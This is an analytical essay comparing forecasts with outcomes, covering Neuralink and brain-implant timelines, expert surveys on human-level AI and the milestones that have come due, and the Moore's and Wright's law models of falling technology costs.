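Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop a wireless brain implant. A robot inserts the implant's electrodes, which sit on flexible threads. The table compares the dates that Musk and the company announced with what happened. The earliest dates come from The Economist's *Using thought to control machines* (2018). Most of the dates for human trials come from Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk's missed deadlines for FDA approval of Neuralink brain-chip trials* (2023) and Futurism.

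| Announced | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Clinical use by people with disabilities by 2021 | Still only in trials in December 2026 |
| 2017 | Devices for people without disabilities in 8–10 years | Not on sale in December 2026 |
| July 2019 | Human trials in 2020 | First implant in January 2024 |
| February 2021 | Human trials in 2021 | First implant in January 2024 |
| Late 2021 | Human trials in 2022 | First implant in January 2024 |
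| November 2022 | FDA permission for trials by spring 2023 | Permission in May 2023 |
| November 2022 | First human implant within six months | About eight months late |
| January 2025 | 20–30 more implants in 2025 | Probably 18 at most |
| December 2025 | High-volume production in 2026 | Just over 30 people implanted in total by late November 2026 |

Four of the forecasts gave a deadline for the first human implant or trial. Each time, the wait was two to three and a half times as long as Musk had predicted. All four concerned the same event, so they are not independent tests, but the repeated error suggests that Musk wasn't learning much from earlier misses.

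Musk's early dates for human trials had little basis. He predicted imminent trials several times before Neuralink asked the FDA for permission in early 2022, according to The National's *US regulators reject Elon Musk's bid to test brain chips in humans* (2023). The FDA refused. Jacobs's *Neuralink wants to automate brain surgery and mass produce implants by 2026* describes the agency's reported concerns, which included the lithium battery, how surgeons would remove the implant, and the precision of the surgery.

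Sceptics made mistakes as well. When news of the refusal came out in March 2023, Fortune (2023) wrote that approval would not come by the spring either. The FDA gave permission that May. Musk's record was a good reason to expect a delay, but the magazine had treated it as proof that the next forecast would fail.

In November 2023 Bloomberg obtained a more detailed plan, which Becker's Spine's *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials* summarizes. Neuralink intended to perform 11 surgeries in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 79 in 2026, or 117 in all, then 499 in 2027 and 22,204 by 2030. Bloomberg's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025) reported Musk's statement in January 2025 that three people had received implants. The total was 12 by September 2025 and 21 when The Debrief reported on it in early 2026. On 25 November 2026, the company reported "30+", roughly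 a quarter of the surgeries it had planned for 2024 through 2026.

Musk forecast that in 2026 Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" and almost entirely automate the surgery, with threads that pass through the brain's outer membrane so that surgeons need not remove it (Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* quotes the announcement). Musk gave no number for "high-volume", and a company can manufacture devices without implanting them, so the number of patients does not prove whether the production forecast came true. However, with less than a month of the year left, Neuralink had added only about ten to twenty recipients since the start of 2026, so if it had produced thousands of implants, almost all of them would have gone unused.

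Another of Musk's forecasts was still open. On 3 December 2026, he announced that the first human implant of Blindsight, which stimulates the brain to give blind people some basic vision, would come soon. In *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, zhangguanghua (2026) added a deadline, predicting that it would most likely happen before the end of the year.

### The first approval, and whether it was "in the brain"

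The first approval for sale went to NEO, the Chinese implant that controls a robotic glove, on 13 March 2026. The Shanghai company Neuracle makes it. The approval covers people aged 18 to 60 who can't grasp with their hands because of a spinal cord injury in the neck, but who still have some movement in their upper arms. Their diagnosis must be at least a year old.

Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that all 32 patients in the main trial improved at grasping. One man trained for at least six hours a day and could later write his name with the device removed. That is encouraging, but it suggests that some of the benefit came from the training. Fudan, whose hospital led the trial, gives no comparison with patients who trained as hard without an implant.

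News reports disagree about where NEO's electrodes are. Reuters called NEO an invasive system, which it defined as having electrodes "inserted directly into the brain", but in the next sentence called the implantation extradural, meaning outside the brain's tough outer membrane. "Extradural" is correct, as Isaacs-Thomas explains in *ICYMI* (2026).

Whether a forecast that "brain implants will be on sale" has come true therefore depends on its resolution criterion.

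| What counts as a brain implant on sale | When it happened |
|---|---|
| Any long-term implant in the head or neck, including stimulators | Before 2004 |
| A surgically placed device that reads brain signals so that a person can control a machine | March 2026, in China |
| The same, with approval in the United States | Not by December 2026 |
| The same, with electrodes that enter the brain itself | Apparently not by December 2026 |

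Cyberkinetics estimated in 2004 that more than 50,000 Americans had long-term implants in the head or neck, for Parkinson's disease, epilepsy or hearing loss. The company's 2007 date has a timing error of +19 years under the second criterion. But the company was describing a product with electrodes in the brain for the American market, so the error is at least +20 years and still growing. Bainbridge's panel was more cautious, giving a median date of 2030 for a much more ambitious goal, interfaces that transform whole industries.

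Very few people have received brain implants that let them control a machine. Trials enrolled 67 volunteers between 1998 and 2023, and about 150 people had received such an implant by mid-2026. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of all recipients got their implants after 2023, and NEO and Neuralink account for most of the increase.

### Why the products took so long

Electrodes that record well on the day of surgery may not do so a year later, because they shift slightly inside the brain and scar tissue forms around them. Nagle's array apparently short-circuited towards the end of his 14 months with it, according to The Spokesman-Review. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled back within weeks of the operation and left him with fewer working electrodes. According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), Neuralink changed how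 it processed the remaining signals and reported that his performance improved. Other implants have held up well. Works in Progress' *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025) describes a woman who could still control a cursor 1,000 days after surgery, and Nathan Copeland, who was still working with researchers in 2025 using an implant from 2014. Regulators need to know how often each outcome occurs, which takes years of use by many patients to find out.

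The signals also drift even when the hardware is working. Copeland has to retrain the software every day, and its accuracy can slip within a few hours or when he reclines at a different angle. This is manageable in a laboratory with technicians, but a product has to work at home, with no engineer present, for someone who can't move their hands.

Scientists still don't understand the brain well enough to design around such problems. Nicolelis said in 2001 that they had only "first impressions" of how it works, and Donoghue said much the same in 2018. Implants also sample very little of the brain. A 2011 analysis cited by The Economist found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. In 2008 Nicolelis had recorded 500 neurons and wanted to exchange signals with up to 10,000 for a robotic suit that would let paralysed people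 walk. At that rate of doubling, reaching 10,000 would take about 30 years.

Designers of brain implants must choose between better signals and less risk. Electrodes inside the brain can pick up individual neurons, but inserting them can damage tissue, and any wire through the scalp can let in infection. Ian Burkhart, who had regained some use of his hands in a trial, had his implant removed in 2021 after the wound around its socket became infected. Recording from outside the tissue gives a blurrier signal. In Palmer's *Brains and machines*, one researcher argues that this is enough for simple intentions, such as grasping something, while another says that moving individual fingers requires more precision. NEO, the first device to win approval, fits this account because it avoids the brain tissue and performs one simple movement, which is much less than the thought-controlled wheelchairs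 and robot arms that Surgenor envisaged.

Trials take years and have to run one after another. Neuralink took almost three years to go from its first patient to permission for its pivotal trial, the larger study meant to support an application to sell the device. Participants commit to about 24 months, according to unwire.hk, and a US government commission puts the FDA's review of a new brain implant at 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink waits for 24 months of data from even one patient implanted in January 2027, approval would come between January and July 2030. Reuters described investor documents from 2025 in which the company expected approval by 2029. It could still meet that date by applying with less follow-up. NeuroPace, which makes an implant that detects and stops epileptic seizures, took 20 years to develop its technology and get approval.

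Small markets make it hard to pay for all this. Surgenor counted about 160,000 Americans with no use of their arms and legs and valued the market at $2 billion. Many of these people can use voice commands or eye-tracking without an operation. Andrew Schwartz, a neuroscientist at the University of Pittsburgh, doubted in 2005 that BrainGate would improve life for anyone who could still talk or blink. If he was right, the company's market was much smaller than 160,000 people.

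Those investors also had to wait a long time for any return. Donoghue describes several "valleys of death" between the laboratory and the clinic, one of them financial, because the long payback period deters most investors. Burkhart's study had run out of funds by the time his implant was removed. But a lack of money only partly explains the slow progress. Neuralink raised $650 million in a single round in 2025, about forty times as much as Cyberkinetics had raised by March 2005, and it still took ten years from its founding to reach a pivotal trial.

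Companies also have reasons to announce early dates, which can attract investors, staff and patients. When a reporter asked Nagle whether Cyberkinetics had rushed into human trials, he replied, "I think they needed this to get funding". A date that helps a company raise money may be a poor forecast, even if it is a sensible target for the company's engineers.

### Where implants did better

Some electronic implants have become routine. By 2018 more than 300,000 people had cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, and about 150,000 had stimulators deep in the brain for Parkinson's disease. So patients will accept surgery, and regulators will approve implants, when the benefit is large enough. But a BCI has a harder task than these devices, because it has to decode what a person intends from a tiny sample of neurons, whereas they send a signal that the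 brain responds or adapts to.

Machine learning has made that much easier. In a study published in August 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis gave a speech implant to Casey Harrell, whose motor neurone disease (ALS) had left him effectively unable to speak. Four small arrays recorded the signals from his attempts to move his lips, jaw and tongue. Software matched these to the basic sounds of speech, and a language model then predicted the words. After 30 minutes of training, the system got more than 99% of sentences right with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and 90 more minutes of training brought accuracy to 90%. Accuracy later reached 97.5% and was still at that level eight months after the study began.

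Sergey Stavisky, who led the study, told Works in Progress that this would have been impossible ten years earlier because the algorithms were not good enough. His group had benefited from a trillion-dollar industry developing AI for other purposes. Control of computers improved as well. With his implant, Arbaugh reached about 8 bits per second, a standard measure of speed and accuracy, compared with about 10 for someone using a mouse.

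A forecaster in 2001 who extrapolated from the slow growth in the number of recorded neurons would have underestimated this progress, because better software got more out of the same kind of electrodes. Harrell's system still connects to a bank of computers through two cables on his scalp, and it must go through the same trials as any other implant.

Experts still tend to expect the next stage in about five years. In June 2025 Works in Progress reported that researchers and company founders expected the first FDA-approved devices to reach the market within five years. In March 2026 a leading Chinese specialist told Reuters that the technology could move into practical public use in China in three to five years, the same range that Cyberkinetics gave in 2004. More evidence supports the newer forecasts, because one device is already on sale in China and the FDA has permitted a pivotal trial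 of another, while Cyberkinetics had implanted its device in one patient when it made its forecast.

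## Forecasts about human-level AI and what happened

Human-level AI has no clear arrival date like the day a regulator approves a brain implant, and forecasters have defined it in many different ways. But they have been predicting it since the 1950s, so there are plenty of predictions to compare.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions collected by the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found. Ninety-five gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's. Their best-known conclusion was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The experts also disagreed with one another, often by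 fifty years.

Armstrong had to convert each prediction to a single date to compare them. This meant using the midpoint of a range, or the year by which someone gave AI a 50% chance, and making a judgement call on phrases such as "within thirty years". AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains that this method can make "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" look fifty years apart. AI Impacts removed duplicates and survey results, which left 65 predictions, and interpreted the wording differently. Its median date for AI becoming more likely than not was 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method.

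### The misread column

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, found that the best-known conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that the published data had no column for expertise. Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the "expert authority" column as a list of experts. The label seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. The number of predictions with that label, 62, exactly matched the number of supposed experts, and Sotala agreed that this misreading was probably the source of the error.

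Armstrong and Sotala had therefore compared predictions based on expert intuition with all the others. Kurzweil and four other well-known figures appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them. "General AI" here means research aimed directly at human-level AI.

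| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| General-AI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

General-AI researchers chose the 10–25 year range twice as often as other AI researchers, but the groups were small. The percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 predictions and 6 of 22, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts predict the same dates as everyone else, but it doesn't prove that they predict different ones. It also can't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

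Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to distrust experts, which the error does not affect. People's judgement improves when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone predicting human-level AI may wait decades to find out. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied five famous cases in a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

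### Lifetimes and publicity

There is little evidence that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, a cynical idea that Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. If it were true, older people would expect AI in fewer years than younger people do. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and the number of years until the predicted date. Armstrong and Sotala had also checked 55 predictions and found that only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. A weak tendency could go unnoticed in a collection this small, but probably not one strong enough to be called a law.

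Choosing to publish a prediction seems to matter more than age. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of roughly similar people, who gave a date because they were asked. Overall, the survey dates were about a decade later. The median was 2051 for AI researchers' public statements and 2062 for AI researchers in one set of interviews. The gap was smaller and less consistent among general-AI researchers. The median for Bainbridge's panel was 2085, 23 years later than for comparable public statements.

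That estimate is rough, because AI Impacts had few predictions in each group and included the interviews in both. It may also be too low, because someone who publicly says "we will have AI by 2060" may think it likely by 2040, but the collection records 2060. The gap probably exists because people with exciting views or strong agendas are keener to publish. A reader who learns about AI forecasts from interviews and books would therefore get an earlier date than the field as a whole would give.

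### Surveys from 2006 to 2026

Surveys avoid some of this selection, although respondents to the early ones were whoever happened to be at a conference. In July 2006, Dartmouth College hosted a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of those who answered a poll there said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Nobody recorded how many people answered. Many respondents were probably students, and some may have thought "every aspect" included consciousness.

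AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that 21 attendees surveyed at a 2009 conference of general-AI researchers gave median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Their dates changed by only a few years when they were asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding, though because of a typing error some were asked about just $1 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, surveyed people at an Oxford conference, who gave a median date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence, with a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom described this group as small and self-selected.

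In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. Respondents estimated when there would be a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

In 2016 researchers began surveying authors from the main machine-learning conferences, a much better sample. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 authors and received 352 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated most of the questions in 2022 and 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The questions in all three surveys were about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a far more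 demanding standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which was doing most professions as well as a typical person, so the dates should be later even if everyone held the same beliefs.

| Year of survey | Who answered | Event | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Conference attendees, number unknown | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 or never for 82% |
| 2009 | 21 conference attendees | Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
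| 2011 | Self-selected conference attendees | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–2013 | AI and related experts | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same | 2047 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

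In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey teams fitted a smooth curve to each set of three and averaged the curves. The dates given for these surveys are the years in which the average reached 50%, not the median answers. A single year doesn't show how uncertain the researchers were, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points instead. In the combined answers to the questions about tasks and occupations, the researchers gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

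Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues offered them $50 each, described the topic vaguely in the invitations and compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. They found no sign of a large bias, though people working in industry and highly cited authors were less likely to respond. The team ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

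The 2026 row comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the panel's members. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The event was an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

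The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that condition, the median year is about 2057, because the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

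The panel's date is later than the AI researchers' 2047, although the event the panel forecast excludes physical work. The panel contains different people and counts AI as having arrived only when most of its members agree, so the later date doesn't mean experts became more cautious between 2023 and 2026.

### How wording changes the date

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of the researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. This group's date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

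Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems large enough to justify a gap of 69 years.

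The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Some researchers gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years. The two versions should produce the same curve, but in 2023 the forecasts reached 50% after 17 years when researchers chose the years and after 34 when they chose the probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the survey team averaged them.

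Forecasts also varied with where the researchers had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. The date in a headline such as "experts predict human-level AI by 2047" therefore depends heavily on who answered and which version of the question they saw.

### Milestones that have come due

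Forecasts for narrower tasks are easier to check. In 2016 the researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and they expected it to reach 20 of them within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Grace and colleagues pointed out that the results would eventually provide evidence of the experts' reliability. The table covers only mathematics, programming and a few other tasks with fairly clear tests, which is too narrow a set to calculate an overall success rate.

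| Task | 50% date, from 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | About right (2019) |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Apparently not yet |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a description and examples | 2024 | Two or three years too late |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades at school | 2026 | About three years too late |
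| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | About 25 years too late |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals, unaided | 2059 | Open on a strict reading; looks much too late |

The researchers' dates for language and simple programming were only slightly too late, but their dates for mathematics were decades too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with the best human score of 90. The researchers had expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before a machine could do this well on the Putnam.

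In 2023, Grace and colleagues added a harder mathematical task. An AI would receive a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human input. A foundation offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The surveyed researchers expected an AI to do this about 20 years after one could write a bestselling novel. The order of the milestones in the published chart suggests a date later than 2047, the year given for machines outperforming people at every task. That order makes some sense, because mathematicians had not solved most of these problems either.

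AI solved the first of them in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced it over 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

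The Riemann proof probably fails the 2023 test's condition about human input, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work. The Navier–Stokes proof comes closer to meeting the test, although a mathematician disputes whether OpenAI's method was its own. If either proof counts, the researchers' predicted date was at least 20 years too late. Even on a strict reading of the test, AI is much less than 20 years from passing it.

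Smaller groups had also made probability forecasts about these problems. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked Metaculus users about the period before July 2025, and the 73 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. They were right to think it unlikely, though an AI solved one about fourteen months after the deadline. Another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), had a probability of 38% in November 2025. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035 in June 2026, but only 17 people had answered. That question is harder to satisfy because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

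The expert panel had to forecast only whether AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040, as judged by five mathematicians, but its members were badly divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. If the judges accept the 2026 proofs, a forecast of 81% will have a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 30% will have a score of 0.49. Under Lehmann's rule of waiting for the deadline, neither forecast should enter a calibration record until 2040.

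AI programming also advanced faster than the researchers had expected. In 2023 they gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and coding agents could do this by 2026. They placed only six of the 39 tasks more than ten years away, including writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference.

### Sceptics who were wrong

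Sceptics have generally published fewer dates than optimists, which makes them harder to prove wrong. But some said clearly what machines would be unable to do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored with chess. However, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing except play chess.

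The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that machines could never match human minds, because a formal system cannot prove certain statements about itself that people can recognise as true. Armstrong and Sotala tried to extract a testable prediction from this and settled on a weak one, that self-reference would cause problems for AI which programmers would have to solve. AI's success in mathematics shows that Lucas's argument was a poor guide to which mathematical problems machines would solve, though it does not refute his argument about formal systems.

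In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could check. That prediction looked weak by the end of 2026, though Marcus could still be right if AI fails on some proofs, because he specified arbitrary ones. His prediction that AI would not be able to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen looked much safer.

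The 41% who answered "never" in 2006 can't be proved wrong until a machine simulates every aspect of human intelligence, and perhaps not even then if they meant consciousness. Another 41% said it would take more than 50 years, which will be wrong only if it happens before 2056. Neither answer should be recorded as a failure yet, although both may look too pessimistic now.

### Why the errors ran both ways

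Many early forecasters began with hardware because it had a trend they could extend. They estimated how much computing the brain does, worked out when a computer would match it, and predicted human-level AI for about that date. Kurzweil's argument was a more elaborate version of this. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this reasoning works only if AI needs no new ideas. They distinguished "grind", which is progress that enough money and work will produce, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. Lower chip prices come mostly from grind. In 2000, no measured trend showed that programs trained to predict text would learn to write software.

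Some people expected fast computers to be enough and predicted AI too early, since the right methods took longer to appear. Others saw no promising method in 2006, so they had little reason to predict AI at all and missed how quickly AI would improve once researchers found a method that got steadily better with more computing power.

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, though they added that its age suggested it probably would not be solved soon. It was solved 14 years later, by a method they had not considered. Their main point still holds, since hardly anyone had predicted 2026 and it would have been unwise to try. But a problem can be solved soon even if nobody can predict when, and the experts who expected such problems to be solved in the late 2040s seem to have mistaken an unpredictable date for a distant one.

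AI also gained abilities in an unexpected order. The researchers appear to have ranked tasks partly by how hard people find them, as Neild and Pearson did with their sequence of school exams. By that measure, folding a shirt is much easier than proving a new theorem. A machine's progress may depend more on whether it can practise easily and check its own answers. A computer can verify a proof in Lean without a person, but a robot has to handle real cloth, which behaves differently every time. This explanation fits what happened, though nobody has tested it against the full list of milestones.

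Experts were also slow to change their minds. Between 2016 and 2022, their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060, while language models went from producing clumsy sentences to writing working code. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by October 2023 the forecast for every task had moved 13 years earlier.

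Keeping the same date for six years can be reasonable if nothing surprising has happened, but the sudden change in 2023 is hard to defend on those grounds because much of the relevant progress had been public since 2020. Many researchers seem to have reacted to a famous product rather than to the research behind it. The surveys questioned different people each time, which could explain a small shift but probably not one of 13 years. In 2023, respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave almost the same date as the whole sample.

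Part of the apparent slowness comes from the method. The curves fitted to the answers start at the survey date, so even a task that AI can already do gets a future date. In 2023, writing simple Python code got a future date even though chatbots were doing it every day.

The expert panel allows a cleaner test because many of the same people answered twice. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. These changes are small for such an eventful nine months, and the panel still expected progress to be too slow on one short-term question. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which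 measures this, had already reported a figure of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups had also underestimated progress on three earlier AI tests.

### What is still unsettled

No AI had met the 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence by December 2026, since machines could not do every physical job better and more cheaply than people. Researchers in 2016 had given a 10% chance that AI would meet it by 2025. The outcome fits that forecast, but one result is almost no evidence of how well calibrated they were. The date by which they gave it a 50% chance is still 35 years away.

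The definition covers *every* task, so its date depends on the last task that machines master. The forecasts of 2047 and 2061 may be far too late, but the mathematics results alone don't show this. Being 25 years early on the Putnam doesn't bring the date closer if robots still struggle with plumbing, unless AI that is good at mathematics and programming also speeds up research on robots, which is plausible and hard to measure. In 2023 the median researcher gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That figure looks too low, since AI was writing most of the code at leading companies by 2026.

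AI could meet definitions limited to mental work much sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that hundreds of participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their forecasts for that year's AI tests were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional with views common among people who work on AI safety, so the group was far from a random sample. Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence about whether progress will continue through the hardest remaining tasks.

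Company leaders have given the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That was too early by any definition that requires AI to do all of a person's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Amodei's deadline is still a year away, and the two uses of "almost" will make his prediction hard to judge. For example, an AI that can prove theorems no mathematician can but can't reliably fold a shirt could count as a success or a failure, depending on how a judge weighs the two abilities.

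The expert panel's definition is more precise because it specifies a 90th percentile, 90% of tasks and a limit on cost. Nobody is going to test an AI in every occupation, so the panel will decide by majority vote whether the definition has been met. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the event as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. An AI could meet the main definition years before it met the one in the footnote, and a panelist who had read only one of them might vote based on that one.

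## Tests of extrapolating measured trends

Someone guessing in 2016 when a machine would win a mathematics contest had no long series of measurements to extend. In Mullins's collection, forecasters who had such a series and extended it succeeded more often than anyone else, but they were predicting different events from the experts. A hindcast is a fairer test. Researchers take a long series, hide everything after some past year, forecast the hidden part by a fixed rule and measure the error. They can repeat this from each of the other years in the record, so a single series can produce dozens of scored forecasts.

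### Cost against time, and cost against production

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law means that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(−rt)

Here p(0) is the cost today, t is the number of years from now and r is the yearly rate of decline. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the price of solar modules as $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, falling at a rate of about 0.10 a year. The forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15.

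Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture, proposed a different rule in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units ever made:

p = a × x^(−w)

The constant a sets the scale and w sets how quickly producers learn. Suppose a device costs $1,000 when its makers have produced 10,000 in total, and each doubling of that total cuts the cost by 20%, which makes w about 0.32. After three doublings, at 80,000 units, the device costs $1,000 × 0.8³, or $512. The date it reaches that cost depends on how fast production grows. If total production doubles every two years, it takes six years, and if it doubles every five years, it takes fifteen.

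Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same costs whenever total production grows at a steady percentage rate. In the example where total production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year under both laws. Their predictions differ when production suddenly speeds up or stalls, because under Moore's law the cost keeps falling at the same rate.

### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals, solar power and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For every possible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data and predicted the later costs. They scored the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual cost, so predicting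 twice the true cost was as bad as predicting half of it.

Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Another law, which combined the two, fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A close fit to past data is therefore a poor reason to trust a curve's forecasts.

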